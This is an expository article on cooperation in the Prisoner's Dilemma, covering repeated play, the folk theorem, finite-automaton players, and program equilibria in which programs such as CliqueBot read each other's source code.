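# Cooperation between agents that can read each other's source code in the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma, and the case for Pareto-efficient outcomes

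## The Prisoner's Dilemma, played once and repeatedly

In the Prisoner's Dilemma, two players each choose whether to cooperate or defect without knowing what the other will choose. Defecting gives each player a higher payoff whatever the other does, yet both do worse when both defect than when both cooperate. The game has become the usual model for situations in which people, firms or states could gain by cooperating but have individual reasons not to. Cooperation can still be stable between players who care only about their own payoffs if they meet repeatedly, so that defecting now can lower a player's later payoffs, or if they are computer programs that read each other's source code before acting. The possibility of cooperation raises the questions of whether rational players must avoid outcomes that are worse for both than some alternative, and which of the remaining outcomes they should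 settle on.

Merrill Flood and Melvin Dresher devised the game at the Rand Corporation, where mathematicians were studying military strategy after the Second World War. In early 1950 they persuaded two colleagues to play it a hundred times. The story about prisoners came from the mathematician Albert Tucker, who wanted to explain the game to an audience of psychologists at Stanford. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prisoner's Dilemma* (1997) opens with a version in which a prosecutor holds two suspects in separate cells. If only one confesses, that suspect goes free and the other serves a long sentence. If both confess, they go to prison but get early parole, and if both stay silent, they get token sentences on a lesser charge. Staying silent counts as cooperating with the other suspect, and confessing counts as defecting.

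### A single play

When one player defects and the other cooperates, the defector gets T (the temptation) and the cooperator gets S (the "sucker's" payoff). Each player gets R (the reward) if both cooperate and P (the punishment) if both defect. The game is a Prisoner's Dilemma whenever T > R > P > S. The traditional values are T = 5, R = 3, P = 1 and S = 0. *Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games* (Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner, 2025) uses them in experiments where language models write programs that play the game. In each cell below, the first number is the payoff of the player who picks the row, and the second is that of the player who picks the column.

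| | Column cooperates | Column defects |
|---|---|---|
| **Row cooperates** | 3, 3 | 0, 5 |
| **Row defects** | 5, 0 | 1, 1 |

If Column cooperates, Row gets 3 by cooperating and 5 by defecting. If Column defects, Row gets 0 by cooperating and 1 by defecting. Defection is better in both cases, so it strictly dominates cooperation. The same is true for Column. To see this, each player needs to know only their own payoffs, not what the other will do or whether the other is rational.

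A Nash equilibrium is a pair of strategies from which neither player gains by changing only their own. When the game is played once, mutual defection is the only equilibrium. A player who switches from it to cooperation lowers their payoff from 1 to 0. Under mutual cooperation, either player can raise their payoff from 3 to 5 by defecting. If only one player defects, the cooperator can raise their payoff from 0 to 1 by defecting too. Randomising adds no further equilibrium, since a player who cooperates with any positive probability would gain by shifting that probability to defection.

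One outcome Pareto-dominates another if it is at least as good for both players and strictly better for at least one of them. *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory* (Duclaux, Formenti and colleagues, 2026) applies this definition to the Prisoner's Dilemma. An outcome is Pareto-efficient if no feasible outcome dominates it. Mutual defection, the only equilibrium when the game is played once, is inefficient because it gives each player 1, while mutual cooperation gives each player 3.

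Mutual defection, the equilibrium, is the only one of the four outcomes that is not Pareto-efficient. If Row defects and Column cooperates, Row gets 5 and Column gets 0. Every other outcome gives Row less than 5, so Column cannot do better without Row doing worse. The same holds with the roles reversed. An argument for mutual cooperation in particular therefore needs a premise beyond efficiency, such as that the players' positions are symmetric or that each can insist on some minimum payoff.

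A player can guarantee a payoff of at least 1 by defecting, and an opponent who defects can keep the player from getting more than 1. A payoff of at least 1 is therefore individually rational. One-sided defection gives the cooperator only 0, so a player who foresaw it would never agree to it.

### Averages between the four cells

Players can also reach payoffs between those in the cells by randomising or, if they play many times, by taking turns. Each player's payoff is then an average. The feasible set contains every pair of averages they can produce this way. With the payoffs above, it is a four-sided figure with corners at (1, 1), (5, 0), (3, 3) and (0, 5), where the first number is Row's average and the second is Column's.

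The Pareto frontier, the set of all efficient outcomes, consists of the two upper edges of this figure. One edge runs from (5, 0) to (3, 3), and along it 3 × Row's payoff + 2 × Column's payoff = 15. Row gives up 2 for every 3 that Column gains. The other edge runs from (3, 3) to (0, 5), with the roles reversed.

Requiring each player to average at least 1 cuts off both tips of the feasible set. When Column averages 1, Row can average at most 13/3, or about 4.33, which is the solution of 3x + 2 = 15. The players get these averages by repeating a three-round cycle in which both cooperate in one round, and Row defects while Column cooperates in the other two. Over each cycle, Row collects 3 + 5 + 5 = 13 and Column collects 3 + 0 + 0 = 3. The individually rational part of the feasible set therefore has corners at (1, 1), (13/3, 1), (3, 3) and (1, 13/3). Its efficient outcomes still range from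 one that strongly favours Row to one that strongly favours Column.

Mutual cooperation is on the Pareto frontier only because R is larger than the average of T and S (here, 3 against 2.5). If T were 7 instead of 5, two players who took turns exploiting each other would average 3.5 each, more than the 3 they would get by cooperating in every round. Many treatments of the repeated game, including Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner's, therefore add the condition 2R > T + S.

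### A known number of rounds

The same two players can also play the game repeatedly, for example for ten rounds. Each sees what the other did in earlier rounds, each player's total payoff is the sum over all rounds, and both know that the tenth round is the last. A strategy is now a rule that gives a move for every possible history. It can include rewards and threats, such as "I cooperate as long as you do", which one might expect to make cooperation worthwhile.

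This hope fails under backward induction, the method of solving a game from its last move to its first. Nothing follows round 10, so it is a single play, and both players defect and get 1 each, whatever happened before. Both can foresee this in round 9, and their choices there can't change it. Each player's total over the last two rounds is therefore the round 9 payoff from the table plus 1. Mutual cooperation in round 9 brings 4 each, one-sided defection brings 6 to the defector and 1 to the cooperator, and mutual defection brings 2 each. Adding the same number to every payoff doesn't change how they compare, so defection still dominates. The same reasoning applies to round 8, with 2 added instead of 1, and so on back to round 1, where 9 is added. The players therefore defect in every round and finish with 10 each, while steady cooperation would have given them 30 each.

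This reasoning yields a subgame-perfect equilibrium, a pair of strategies that remain best replies to each other after every possible history, including histories that never occur. Nash equilibrium is less strict because it allows threats that a player would not want to carry out. Even so, Neyman notes in *Cooperation, Repetition, and Automata* that every equilibrium of the finitely repeated game still leads to defection in every round.

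To see why, suppose an equilibrium led to some cooperation, and consider the last round in which either player cooperates. A player who cooperates in that round would do better to defect then and in every later round, which contradicts equilibrium. Defecting in that round gains the player 2 if the opponent cooperates and 1 if the opponent defects. The player loses nothing in later rounds, because both players were already going to get 1 in each, and a player who defects gets at least 1 whatever the opponent does.

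In practice, Flood and Dresher's subjects did not defect throughout their hundred rounds, and according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, people treat long games of fixed length much like games of indefinite length until the final few rounds. The induction also requires that, after nine rounds of mutual cooperation, each player still be certain that the other will defect in the tenth, based on a theory of rational play that the previous nine rounds contradicted. David Kreps and colleagues showed in 1982 that if a player assigns even a small probability to the other following a simple reciprocating strategy, the finite game has equilibria in which both defect only near the end. The induction is valid, but its conclusion depends on the players being certain of each other's rationality, and certain that the other is equally certain.

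### An uncertain end

Backward induction starts from a known last round, so it cannot be applied when each round is followed by another with probability δ < 1. Such a game ends with probability 1, after 1/(1 − δ) rounds on average, but the players never reach a round that they know to be the last. Their expected total payoffs are calculated in the same way as in an endless game where they value a payoff one round later at δ times a payoff now, so δ is called the discount factor in both cases.

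The model is an idealisation. Gregory Kavka observed in 1983 that backward induction applies again as soon as both players know any upper limit on the number of rounds. A shopkeeper who makes at most one sale a second and lives less than a thousand years will not deal with a customer more than a trillion times, so the induction could start at the trillionth sale and run back to today. A constant δ excludes such a limit, because the chance of a further round never falls to zero. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Kavka's argument also attributes an implausible amount of knowledge to people. Players who knew all the chances of continuing would know the exact round at which the chance reaches zero, which no shopkeeper or customer knows.

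With no last round, threats can work. The harshest is grim trigger. A player who follows it cooperates as long as both players have cooperated in every earlier round, and after the first defection by either defects for ever. John Nash had described the strategy as early as his written comments on Flood and Dresher's experiment. When two such players meet, each expects 3 in every round:

3 + 3δ + 3δ² + … = 3/(1 − δ).

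A player who defects gets 5 at once. From then on the opponent defects, the best reply is to defect as well, and every later round brings 1. The total is 5 + δ/(1 − δ). Cooperation is at least as good if

3/(1 − δ) ≥ 5 + δ/(1 − δ).

Multiplying both sides by 1 − δ gives 3 ≥ 5 − 4δ, so δ ≥ 1/2. Defecting later does not help, because the comparison is the same from every later round. For general payoffs, the threshold is (T − R)/(T − P). A threshold of 1/2 is low, since at that value the game lasts only two rounds on average. At δ = 0.9, cooperation is worth 30 and defection 14. The threat of permanent defection is also credible, because once someone has defected, each player expects the other to defect forever, and the best reply to that is to defect.

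### Tit for tat

A milder strategy, tit for tat, cooperates in the first round and then repeats the opponent's previous move. It became famous through two computer tournaments that the political scientist Robert Axelrod held around 1980, in which programs submitted by game theorists played the repeated game against each other. Tit for tat had the highest score in both, even though the designers of the sixty-three entries in the second tournament all knew the results of the first.

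Steady defection against tit for tat earns exactly what it earns against grim trigger, so it stops paying at δ = 1/2. But tit for tat forgives, and forgiveness opens a different line of attack. A player can defect, cooperate in the next round while tit for tat retaliates, defect again once it has returned to cooperation, and so on. The payoffs run 5, 0, 5, 0 and are worth 5/(1 − δ²) in total. Cooperation is at least as good if

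3/(1 − δ) ≥ 5/(1 − δ²).

Since 1 − δ² = (1 − δ)(1 + δ), this reduces to 3(1 + δ) ≥ 5, and so δ ≥ 2/3. The general form of this threshold is (T − R)/(R − S). At δ = 0.6, which lies between the two thresholds, steady cooperation against tit for tat yields 7.5, steady defection 6.5 and alternation about 7.8. A player who compared cooperation only with steady defection would therefore wrongly conclude that cooperation was the best reply.

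Steady cooperation, steady defection and alternation are the only replies to tit for tat that need checking. Tit for tat's next move depends only on the opponent's last one, so the opponent always faces either a cooperation or a defection. Some best reply makes the same choice each time the opponent faces the same move, and any such reply produces one of these three patterns.

Two players who both use tit for tat are thus in Nash equilibrium when δ is at least 2/3. But unlike grim trigger's, their threat to retaliate is not credible. Suppose one of them defects once by mistake. If the other retaliates, as tit for tat prescribes, the two fall into alternating defections, which are worth 5/(1 − δ²) to the retaliator. Ignoring the mistake would restore cooperation, which is worth 3/(1 − δ). When δ is above 2/3, the player does better by ignoring the mistake, because of the same inequality that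 makes tit for tat an equilibrium.

Mistakes matter in practice as well. If each move has any fixed chance of going wrong, however small (below one half), two tit-for-tat players drift in a long game towards an average of (T + R + P + S)/4, which is 2.25 here, no better than choosing at random. Grim trigger fares worse still, since one slip ends cooperation for good. The usual remedy is to forgive some defections. Per Molander calculated in 1985 how often a player can do so without giving an advantage to opponents who defect more often. With 5, 3, 1 and 0 his formula gives the smaller of 1/3 and 1/2, so one defection in three. (The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, which prints the formula, puts the figure at 25 per cent, but that does not follow from it.)

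A strategy's score in a tournament depends on the other strategies entered, so Axelrod's results did not establish which strategy is best. Tit for tat came fourteenth out of fifty in a later tournament that closely followed his design, held for the twentieth anniversary of his book on the subject. The thresholds of 1/2 and 2/3 concern only whether a strategy is a best reply to itself, which does not depend on the other entrants.

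### The folk theorem

Mutual cooperation is only one of many outcomes that threats can sustain. The folk theorem, so called because game theorists knew it before anyone published it, describes all of them. In the simplest version, the game never ends and the players care only about their long-run average payoff. Neyman states that the equilibrium payoffs in this case are exactly the feasible pairs in which each player gets at least the floor. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, these pairs fill the region with corners (1, 1), (13/3, 1), (3, 3) and (1, 13/3). With discounting, equilibrium payoffs can come as close as desired to any feasible pair strictly above the floor for both players, once δ is close enough to 1.

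The proof constructs the equilibrium, and *Finite Automata Play the Repeated Prisoner's Dilemma* (Rubinstein, 1986) describes the construction for this game. It starts with a target pair of average payoffs and a cycle of moves that produces them by mixing the four cells in the right proportions. Each player follows the cycle as long as the other does, and defects forever once the other departs from it. A deviator can gain for a round but then averages 1 per round for the rest of the game, so no deviation raises the long-run average of a player whose target is at least 1.

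The recipe also works for unfair targets. Suppose both players cooperate in odd rounds, while in even rounds Row defects and Column cooperates. Row then averages 4 per round and Column 1.5. Column accepts this because deviating leads to permanent mutual defection, which yields only 1 per round. With discounting, Column is most tempted to defect in an odd round, when following the cycle gives 3/(1 − δ²) and defecting gives 5 + δ/(1 − δ). Following the cycle is better once δ exceeds about 0.84, so above that threshold this unequal arrangement is an equilibrium, as mutual cooperation is.

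Permanent mutual defection is also an equilibrium, for every value of δ. If the opponent will defect whatever the player does, cooperating cannot improve future rounds, so defecting is the best move in each round. There are also equilibria between permanent defection and full cooperation: for any fraction from 0 to 1, there is one in which both players cooperate in that fraction of rounds. Stronger notions of equilibrium rule out few of these outcomes. *Folk Theorems for the Observable Implications of Repeated Games* (Rasmusen, 1992) shows that requiring a perfect equilibrium puts virtually no restriction on what an observer could see over any finite stretch of an infinitely repeated game.

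The folk theorem shows that repetition lets two self-interested players sustain mutual cooperation without a contract or an outside enforcer, provided that the future matters enough to them. It does not imply that they should cooperate, and two players who defect for a hundred rounds may both be playing best replies. The theorem also leaves open whether rational players must avoid the inefficient equilibria, which is disputed.

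### Players with limited memory

All of this assumes that the players can carry out any strategy, however complicated. In the 1980s, some economists dropped this assumption and replaced the players with finite automata, which have a fixed number of internal states. Each state prescribes a move, and the opponent's move determines the next state. The number of states serves as a measure of memory. Unconditional cooperation takes one state, and tit for tat and grim trigger take two. A strategy that answers a defection with exactly three rounds of defection before cooperating again needs four.

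A limit on memory can restore cooperation even when the players know which round is last. *Why Philosophers Should Care About Computational Complexity* (2011) gives the simplest form of this result, which goes back to Abraham Neyman. Cooperation becomes an equilibrium again if the players are automata with at least two states but fewer states than there are rounds.

For example, suppose both players use grim trigger in the ten-round game and neither can have more than nine states. A player who first defects in round 9 gets 5 and then 1, a total of 6, which is what two rounds of cooperation would have paid. Defecting earlier lowers the total. The only profitable deviation is to cooperate for nine rounds and defect in the tenth, which an automaton with nine states cannot do. The opponent makes the same move in each of the first nine rounds, so the automaton's next state depends only on its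 current one. With nine states and ten rounds, some state must occur twice, and the sequence repeats from then on. The state in round 10 has therefore already occurred in an earlier round, where it prescribed cooperation. Backward induction fails at its first step because no player can single out the last round.

This is not a convincing account of ten-round games, because players can easily count to ten. Neyman's own theorem, announced in *Bounded complexity justifies cooperation in the finitely repeated prisoners' dilemma* (1985), is much stronger and allows very large bounds on memory. The survey *Computer Science and Game Theory* states it for a reward of 3. For any whole number k, if the number of states lies between the k-th root and the k-th power of the number of rounds, and the game is long enough, there is an equilibrium in which each player averages more than 3 − 1/k per round.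 For k = 10 the average exceeds 2.9, even though automata at the upper end of that range have far more states than there are rounds and could easily count to the end. However, Neyman also shows that once the number of states grows exponentially with the number of rounds, the equilibria are those of the unrestricted game, which in the Prisoner's Dilemma means constant defection.

*Beyond Nash Equilibrium* (2008) objects that the strategies in these equilibria are quite complex and need large automata, so they do not explain why ordinary people cooperate. It offers a simpler model in which using memory can lower a player's payoff. If it does so for only one player, there is an equilibrium in which that player plays tit for tat and the other cooperates until the last round, then defects. The first player can foresee the final defection, but the memory needed to count the rounds and pre-empt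 it would lower their payoff by more than pre-empting it would add.

A preference for using less memory can also destroy cooperation, as Rubinstein found. *Computer Science and Game Theory* groups his paper with Neyman's as work on the finitely repeated game, but Rubinstein's game has no last round and his result points in the opposite direction. His players care first about their average payoff and, when two automata earn the same average, prefer the one with fewer states. They may also replace their automaton at any point in the game. If both players use grim-trigger automata, they cooperate forever and never enter the punishing state, so each player prefers to delete it. The remaining automaton cooperates unconditionally, so the other player gains by defecting.

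Rubinstein proved that no solution of this game leads to steady mutual cooperation. His payoffs were 3 for one-sided defection, 2 for mutual cooperation, 0 for mutual defection and −1 for the lone cooperator. The players either defect forever or take turns exploiting each other. The fairest such cycle gives each player an average of 1 per round, compared with 2 from mutual cooperation. Taking turns is stable because it regularly uses every state, including those that carry out the threats, so the players have no unused states to discard. The result depends on the strong assumption that players will discard any unused state, however small the benefit, and Rubinstein expressed doubts about details of the model.

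When limits on memory make cooperation an equilibrium, they also allow many other equilibria, as in the folk theorem. *Finitely Repeated Games with Finite Automata* shows that, with suitable bounds on the size of the automata, the set of equilibrium payoffs approaches the entire feasible and individually rational region as the game grows longer. That region includes the payoffs from mutual defection as well as those from mutual cooperation. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy also objects that players in these models cooperate because they lack knowledge or ability, when one might have hoped to explain cooperation by some additional capacity. The ability to read an opponent's source code is such a capacity, and it can make cooperation an equilibrium even when the game is played only once.

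## Programs that read each other's source code

### The program game

A program game starts from an ordinary game, such as a single play of the Prisoner's Dilemma. Each player writes a program to choose their move and submits it without knowing what the other will submit. Each program receives the source code of both programs as input and outputs a move. The players then get the payoffs that the ordinary game assigns to those moves.

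Tennenholtz (2004), in *Program Equilibrium*, gave the model its standard form. A program equilibrium is a pair of programs such that neither player can raise their expected payoff by submitting a different program while the other's stays the same. Write U₁(p, q) and U₂(p, q) for the expected payoffs of Row and Column when Row submits p and Column submits q. The pair (p\*, q\*) is a program equilibrium if

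U₁(p\*, q\*) ≥ U₁(p, q\*) for every program p, and U₂(p\*, q\*) ≥ U₂(p\*, q) for every program q.

This is Nash equilibrium applied to a game whose strategies are programs.

The definition requires every pair of programs to produce a pair of moves. If two programs each began by running the other to see what it would do, neither would ever finish. Tennenholtz prevents this by using a language without loops. Its programs can store values, compare texts and branch on the result, and they always finish. *A Note on the Compatibility of Different Robust Program Equilibria* (Oesterheld, 2022) allows ordinary programs and suggests assigning a default move, such as defecting, to any program that never halts.

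By submitting a program, a player can make a conditional commitment such as "I will cooperate if you do". This is impossible in the ordinary game because the players move simultaneously, so neither can see the other's move before choosing. A program's move can depend on the opponent's source code, and its author cannot change it after submission. The dominance argument for defection therefore fails, because it compares Row's two moves while holding Column's move fixed, and in the program game a change in Row's program can change Column's move.

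However, conditional commitments can contradict each other. *A commitment folk theorem* (Kalai et al., 2010) gives the example of two retailers who each advertise a product at $500 and promise to undercut any competitor's price by $50. No pair of prices satisfies both advertisements. Similarly, in the Prisoner's Dilemma, if one player commits to matching the other's move and the other commits to mismatching, no pair of moves satisfies both commitments. If both commit to matching, the commitments don't determine whether they both cooperate or both defect. Kalai et al. avoid these problems by letting a commitment depend on the other player's commitment instead of the other player's move. In a program game, this means that a program's move can depend on the opponent's source code. Both programs' source code exists before either program runs, so comparing the two always gives a definite result.

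### How a program can contain its own text

A program can check whether its opponent's source code is identical to its own, which is the simplest useful check. To do this, it needs access to its own text. Tennenholtz's language has a built-in expression that provides that access, but programs can also obtain their own text without one.

A program cannot store a complete copy of itself, because the copy would have to contain another copy, and so on without end. A quine, a program that reproduces its own source code, avoids this by storing a template with a gap in it and filling the gap with the template. These three lines of Python use the method to play the Prisoner's Dilemma, with the opponent's source code in the variable `other`.

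```
t = 't = %r\nmine = t %% t\nmove = "cooperate" if other == mine else "defect"'
mine = t % t
move = "cooperate" if other == mine else "defect"
```

The first line stores a template of the whole program. In the template, `%r` marks a gap, `\n` stands for a line break and `%%` for a single percent sign. The second line fills the gap with the template itself, in quotation marks. The result, `mine`, is the exact text of all three lines. The third line compares this text with the opponent's and chooses a move.

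The same trick works in every general-purpose programming language, by a result of Stephen Kleene's called the second recursion theorem. Number all possible programs, and let φₑ be the function that program number e computes. For any computable function f of two numbers, there is a program e such that

φₑ(x) = f(e, x) for every input x.

A programmer can therefore write a program as if it received its own number as input. Nakayama's *Kinship-Recognition and Self-Sacrifice in Prisoners' Dilemma* applies the theorem to players that receive only the opponent's number. Let f(e, x) be "cooperate" if x = e and "defect" otherwise, where e is the program's own number and x is the opponent's. The theorem then gives a program that cooperates with itself and defects against every other program.

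### CliqueBot

This program is known as CliqueBot, and several people found it independently or nearly so. Oesterheld credits it to Preston McAfee (1984), J. V. Howard (1988), Ariel Rubinstein in *Modeling Bounded Rationality* (1998), and Tennenholtz. Howard imagined a tournament in which players wear masks and can't recognise one another as individuals, but receive the opponent's program as data. They can then recognise types, where two players are of the same type if they have the same program. He also wrote a BASIC program that prints "Same Program" when given its own text and "Different Program" when given any other. Tennenholtz traces the idea to John von Neumann's 1945 report on computer design, in which a program is both a set of instructions and a file that other programs can read.

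When two CliqueBots meet, each finds that the other's source code matches its own, so both cooperate and get 3 each. To see that this is an equilibrium, suppose Row submits CliqueBot and consider what Column could submit.

| Column's program | Row's move | Column's move | Column's payoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact copy of CliqueBot | Cooperate | Cooperate | 3 |
| DefectBot, which always defects | Defect | Defect | 1 |
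| CooperateBot, which always cooperates | Defect | Cooperate | 0 |
| CliqueBot with one added space | Defect | Defect | 1 |
| Program that tosses a fair coin | Defect | Either, with equal chance | 0.5 |

Any text other than an exact copy makes Row's program defect. If Column's program then cooperates with probability c, Column gets 1 − c, which is at most 1. If Column's program never halts, Column gets 1 if the default move is to defect and 0 if it is to cooperate. Switching to a different program therefore lowers Column's payoff by at least 2 from the 3 it gets with an exact copy. Choosing at random among several programs gives Column an average of their payoffs, which can't exceed 3. The same holds for Row.

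Column cannot get the temptation payoff of 5, because Row's CliqueBot would have to cooperate while Column's program defects. CliqueBot cooperates only with an exact copy of itself, which cooperates back. CliqueBot is therefore unexploitable, meaning that it never cooperates with an opponent that defects against it.

CliqueBot is not the best program against every opponent, though. Kalai and colleagues describe a divorce in which each side can hire a tough lawyer, who is always aggressive, hire a flexible one, who cooperates only with other flexible lawyers, or appear without a lawyer. Hiring the flexible lawyer is at least as good as any other choice, whatever the other side does, because all flexible lawyers recognise one another. CliqueBot, by contrast, comes in endless versions that differ in spacing or wording, and each version defects against all the others. Only an exact copy of a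 version gets 3 against it, so no program is a best reply to them all.

### The folk theorem for program games

Players can secure outcomes other than mutual cooperation by comparing their programs' source code. Tennenholtz proves a folk theorem like the one for repeated games. In a two-player game, the payoffs of program equilibria are exactly the feasible pairs that give each player at least the payoff they can guarantee themselves whatever the other player does.

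The theorem assumes that the players choose their programs without randomising, but that a program may output probabilities instead of a definite move, from which the computer draws the move independently for each player. "Feasible" payoffs here are those that players can reach in this way.

To prove the theorem, Tennenholtz chooses a feasible pair of payoffs that gives each player at least their floor, and writes a single program that produces it. The program contains a target strategy and a punishment strategy for each player, Row and Column. The punishment strategy holds the other player to their floor. The program compares the opponent's text with its own and plays its target strategy if they match, or its punishment strategy if they differ. When both players submit this program, they get the target payoffs. A player who submits anything else gets at most their floor, so neither gains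 by switching.

Conversely, no equilibrium can give a player less than the floor, because the player can always submit a program that ignores its input and plays a strategy that guarantees the floor. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, DefectBot guarantees a payoff of 1.

The construction supports unfair outcomes as easily as fair ones. Suppose the program's target is for Column to cooperate and for Row to cooperate with probability 1/2. Row's expected payoff is (3 + 5)/2 = 4 and Column's is (3 + 0)/2 = 1.5. Sustaining these averages in the repeated game required a δ above about 0.84, but with programs a single play is enough. Column accepts 1.5 because submitting any other program brings at most 1. Row cannot secretly lower its probability of cooperating from 1/2 to 2/5, because that would change the program's text, which Column's program reads.

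With the payoffs 5, 3, 1 and 0, the players can reach every point in the feasible set by randomising independently. Each edge of the set joins the payoffs of two outcomes that differ in only one player's move, so that player can reach any point on the edge by randomising while the other's move stays fixed. When both players randomise, they can reach every point in the interior. The equilibrium payoffs are therefore the same as in the repeated game without discounting. They include the payoffs from mutual defection, which remains a program equilibrium.

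### Shared randomness and unrestricted programs

In other games, players who randomise independently do worse than they could with shared randomness. Kalai and colleagues consider two players who each either fight or relinquish. If both fight, they get 2 each, and if both relinquish, they get nothing. If only one fights, that player gets 10 and the other 0. A shared coin toss to decide who fights would give each an expected payoff of 5. Without shared randomness, the best equal expected payoff is 3⅛, which they get by each relinquishing with probability 3/8. It is lower because sometimes both fight or both relinquish. Kalai and colleagues give this figure for a version with two ways of fighting and point out that Tennenholtz's equilibria cannot improve on it.

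The players can reach the missing payoffs by randomising when they choose a commitment. Each player submits a plan that assigns every number between 0 and 1 to a cell of the payoff table, a random number from that range, and a fallback move. If the plans agree, the two commitments add the random numbers, drop the whole part, and use what remains to pick a cell. For example, 0.7 and 0.6 add up to 1.3, which leaves 0.3. Under a plan where Row fights if the result is below 0.5 and Column fights otherwise, Row would fight. As long as one player draws their number evenly from the whole interval, the result is evenly distributed too, whatever number the other submits. Neither player can therefore bias the lottery, and they need no outside party to run it. If the plans differ, both play their fallback moves, which they have drawn from their punishment strategies.

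With this device, every feasible and individually rational payoff of a finite two-player game is an equilibrium payoff, including those that need coordinated moves. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, coordination adds no new payoffs when mutual cooperation beats taking turns, but it does when T is 7 instead of 5. Taking turns then gives each player 3.5 on average, while two players who randomise independently can get at most about 3.08 each. The commitments are also voluntary, so players can decline to make one and choose a move directly, and the opponent's commitment cannot depend on which move they choose.

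Fortnow (2008), in *Program Equilibria and Discounted Computation Time*, dropped the restriction to programs without loops. Players can submit any program, but each step a program takes slightly reduces its player's payoff. Fortnow suggests a reduction of about one part in a trillion per step, so a billion steps would reduce the payoff by about 0.1 per cent. A player whose program never halts gets zero, the lowest possible payoff.

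Unrestricted programs can run each other, and Fortnow uses this to punish more effectively. When the texts don't match, the punishing program simulates the opponent's move and then makes whichever move is worst for the opponent. If the opponent also simulates the punisher, both programs may run forever, but the opponent then earns nothing. Moving second can lower the payoff the opponent can guarantee itself. Suppose two players each pick a side of a coin, and one wins 1 if the sides match while the other wins 1 if they differ. Either can secure an average of 1/2 by picking at random, but a punisher that has already simulated the opponent's choice can hold the opponent to 0. In the Prisoner's Dilemma the guaranteed payoff stays at 1, because DefectBot gets at least 1 however the punisher responds.

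Fortnow's folk theorem also covers coordinated moves, using a lottery like the one Kalai and colleagues use. Players reach the target payoffs only approximately, because comparing texts takes time, and the theorem requires that each player could do better than their floor. A player already certain of getting the most the game offers would save computing time by submitting a program that moves at once without reading anything.

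### Ten rounds with one program

Backward induction leads players to defect in all ten rounds of a ten-round game when they choose each move as they go. In the program version, each player instead submits one program that makes all ten moves, and the programs read each other before round 1. A ten-round CliqueBot cooperates in every round if the opponent's text is identical to its own and defects in every round otherwise. Two copies each get 3 per round, for a total of 30 each.

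CliqueBot defects from the start against a program modified to cooperate for nine rounds and defect in the last. The instruction to defect in round 10 is part of the program's text, so CliqueBot detects the difference before round 1. The modified program therefore earns only 1, instead of the 9 × 3 + 5 = 32 it would earn if CliqueBot cooperated in every round. The most it could earn against CliqueBot is 10, by defecting throughout.

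Backward induction cannot start here because the player makes no separate decision in round 10. The player only decides which program to submit, and changing the program's instruction for round 10 changes how the opponent plays from round 1 onwards.

This equilibrium therefore does not require patient players, whereas grim trigger deters only players who care enough about later rounds. Against CliqueBot, a player who submits a different program never collects the temptation payoff of 5. That player gets at most 1 in every round, instead of 3 from mutual cooperation, so it does not matter how much weight the player gives to each round. Kalai and colleagues conclude more generally that players with suitable commitments do not need repetition to escape the conflict in the Prisoner's Dilemma.

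The game changes if the players exchange new programs before every round, with each program making only one move. If both submit CliqueBot every time, they again earn 30. A player who switches to DefectBot in round 10 gets 1 in that round instead of 3 and finishes with 28. Defecting in the last round therefore lowers the player's total by 2, whereas with a single program it lowers the total by at least 20. Backward induction does not force defection here, because round 10 is itself a program game in which cooperation is an equilibrium.

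The larger penalty makes more agreements possible. In the unequal arrangement from the repeated game, Column always cooperates and Row defects in even rounds, so Row would earn 40 over the ten rounds and Column 15. When each player submits one program for the whole game, this arrangement is an equilibrium, since Column would get at most 10 by submitting anything else. When the players exchange new programs each round, the arrangement fails in round 10. Column is supposed to submit a program that will get 0, but could submit DefectBot and get 1, and Row would have no later round in which to punish this.

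In both games, the program the opponent reads must be the program that plays. If players could secretly replace their programs after the opponent had read them, the text would be no more binding than a verbal promise. Each player could then switch to a program that defects in the last round and hope for a payoff of 32. Both would foresee this, and backward induction would apply again from round 10 to round 1.

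### One added space

CliqueBot's weakness is that it cooperates only with exact copies of itself. Howard noted that adding a few spaces to a program's source code creates a player of a different type, even though in most languages the spaces don't change what the program does. If two players submit versions of CliqueBot that differ by one space, both programs defect and each player gets 1. Different variable names or comments have the same effect. Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer, in *Characterising Simulation-Based Program Equilibria*, describe the equilibria behind Tennenholtz's folk theorem as very brittle for this reason.

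The problem is serious for players who cannot agree on a text beforehand. Suppose each picks one of n versions of CliqueBot at random. Their choices match with probability 1/n, so each player's expected payoff is 1 + 2/n. With a hundred versions, that is 1.02, barely more than the 1 each gets from mutual defection. Kalai and colleagues compare the situation to a buyer and a seller in an estate agent's office with a large stack of contracts, where the sale goes through only if both sign the same one. They would probably fail without talking, but even non-binding talk makes success fairly likely. Exact matching is therefore workable for two people who can send each other a file, but much less useful to strangers who write their programs separately.

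One fix is to cooperate with every program on an approved list. Two programs cannot each contain the other's complete text, but *Loebian cooperation version 2*, a post on the forum LessWrong, points out that the recursion theorem also allows programs to refer to each other. Each entry on the list needs checking, because if a listed program defected against the program using the list, an opponent could submit it and get 5. Two players who submit the same list-using program are therefore in equilibrium only if every program on the list cooperates with it. Even a carefully checked list leaves out programs that would cooperate but that its author has never seen.

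Instead of a list, a program might use a rule, such as ignoring comments and spaces before comparing the texts. But indentation can change what a Python program does, so a careless rule could accept a program that defects. Nakayama generalises CliqueBot to programs that recognise their "kin", where kinship is some relation between programs that a computer can always check. He uses the recursion theorem to prove that such programs exist. They cooperate with a wider family of programs than just exact copies, but he also proves that under a given kinship relation they cannot recognise members of any other family.

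Ideally, a program would cooperate with any opponent that behaves as it does, even if their source code differs. Van der Hoek, Witteveen and Wooldridge (2013), in *Program equilibrium*, point out that this is impossible in general, because whether two programs behave the same is undecidable, meaning that no program can answer correctly for every pair. They therefore replace programs with a simpler kind of strategy that a computer can analyse.

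In this model, a strategy is a tree in which each branching point offers two moves. The player chooses between them according to a condition, which can refer to anything the players do, including what they will do in later rounds. In a two-round game, for instance, a player can cooperate in round 1 on condition that the opponent cooperates in round 2. An outcome consists of one path through each player's tree, and it is coherent if every move in it satisfies the condition attached to that move. Conditions are tested by model checking, an established technique for verifying whether a system with finitely many states has a given property.

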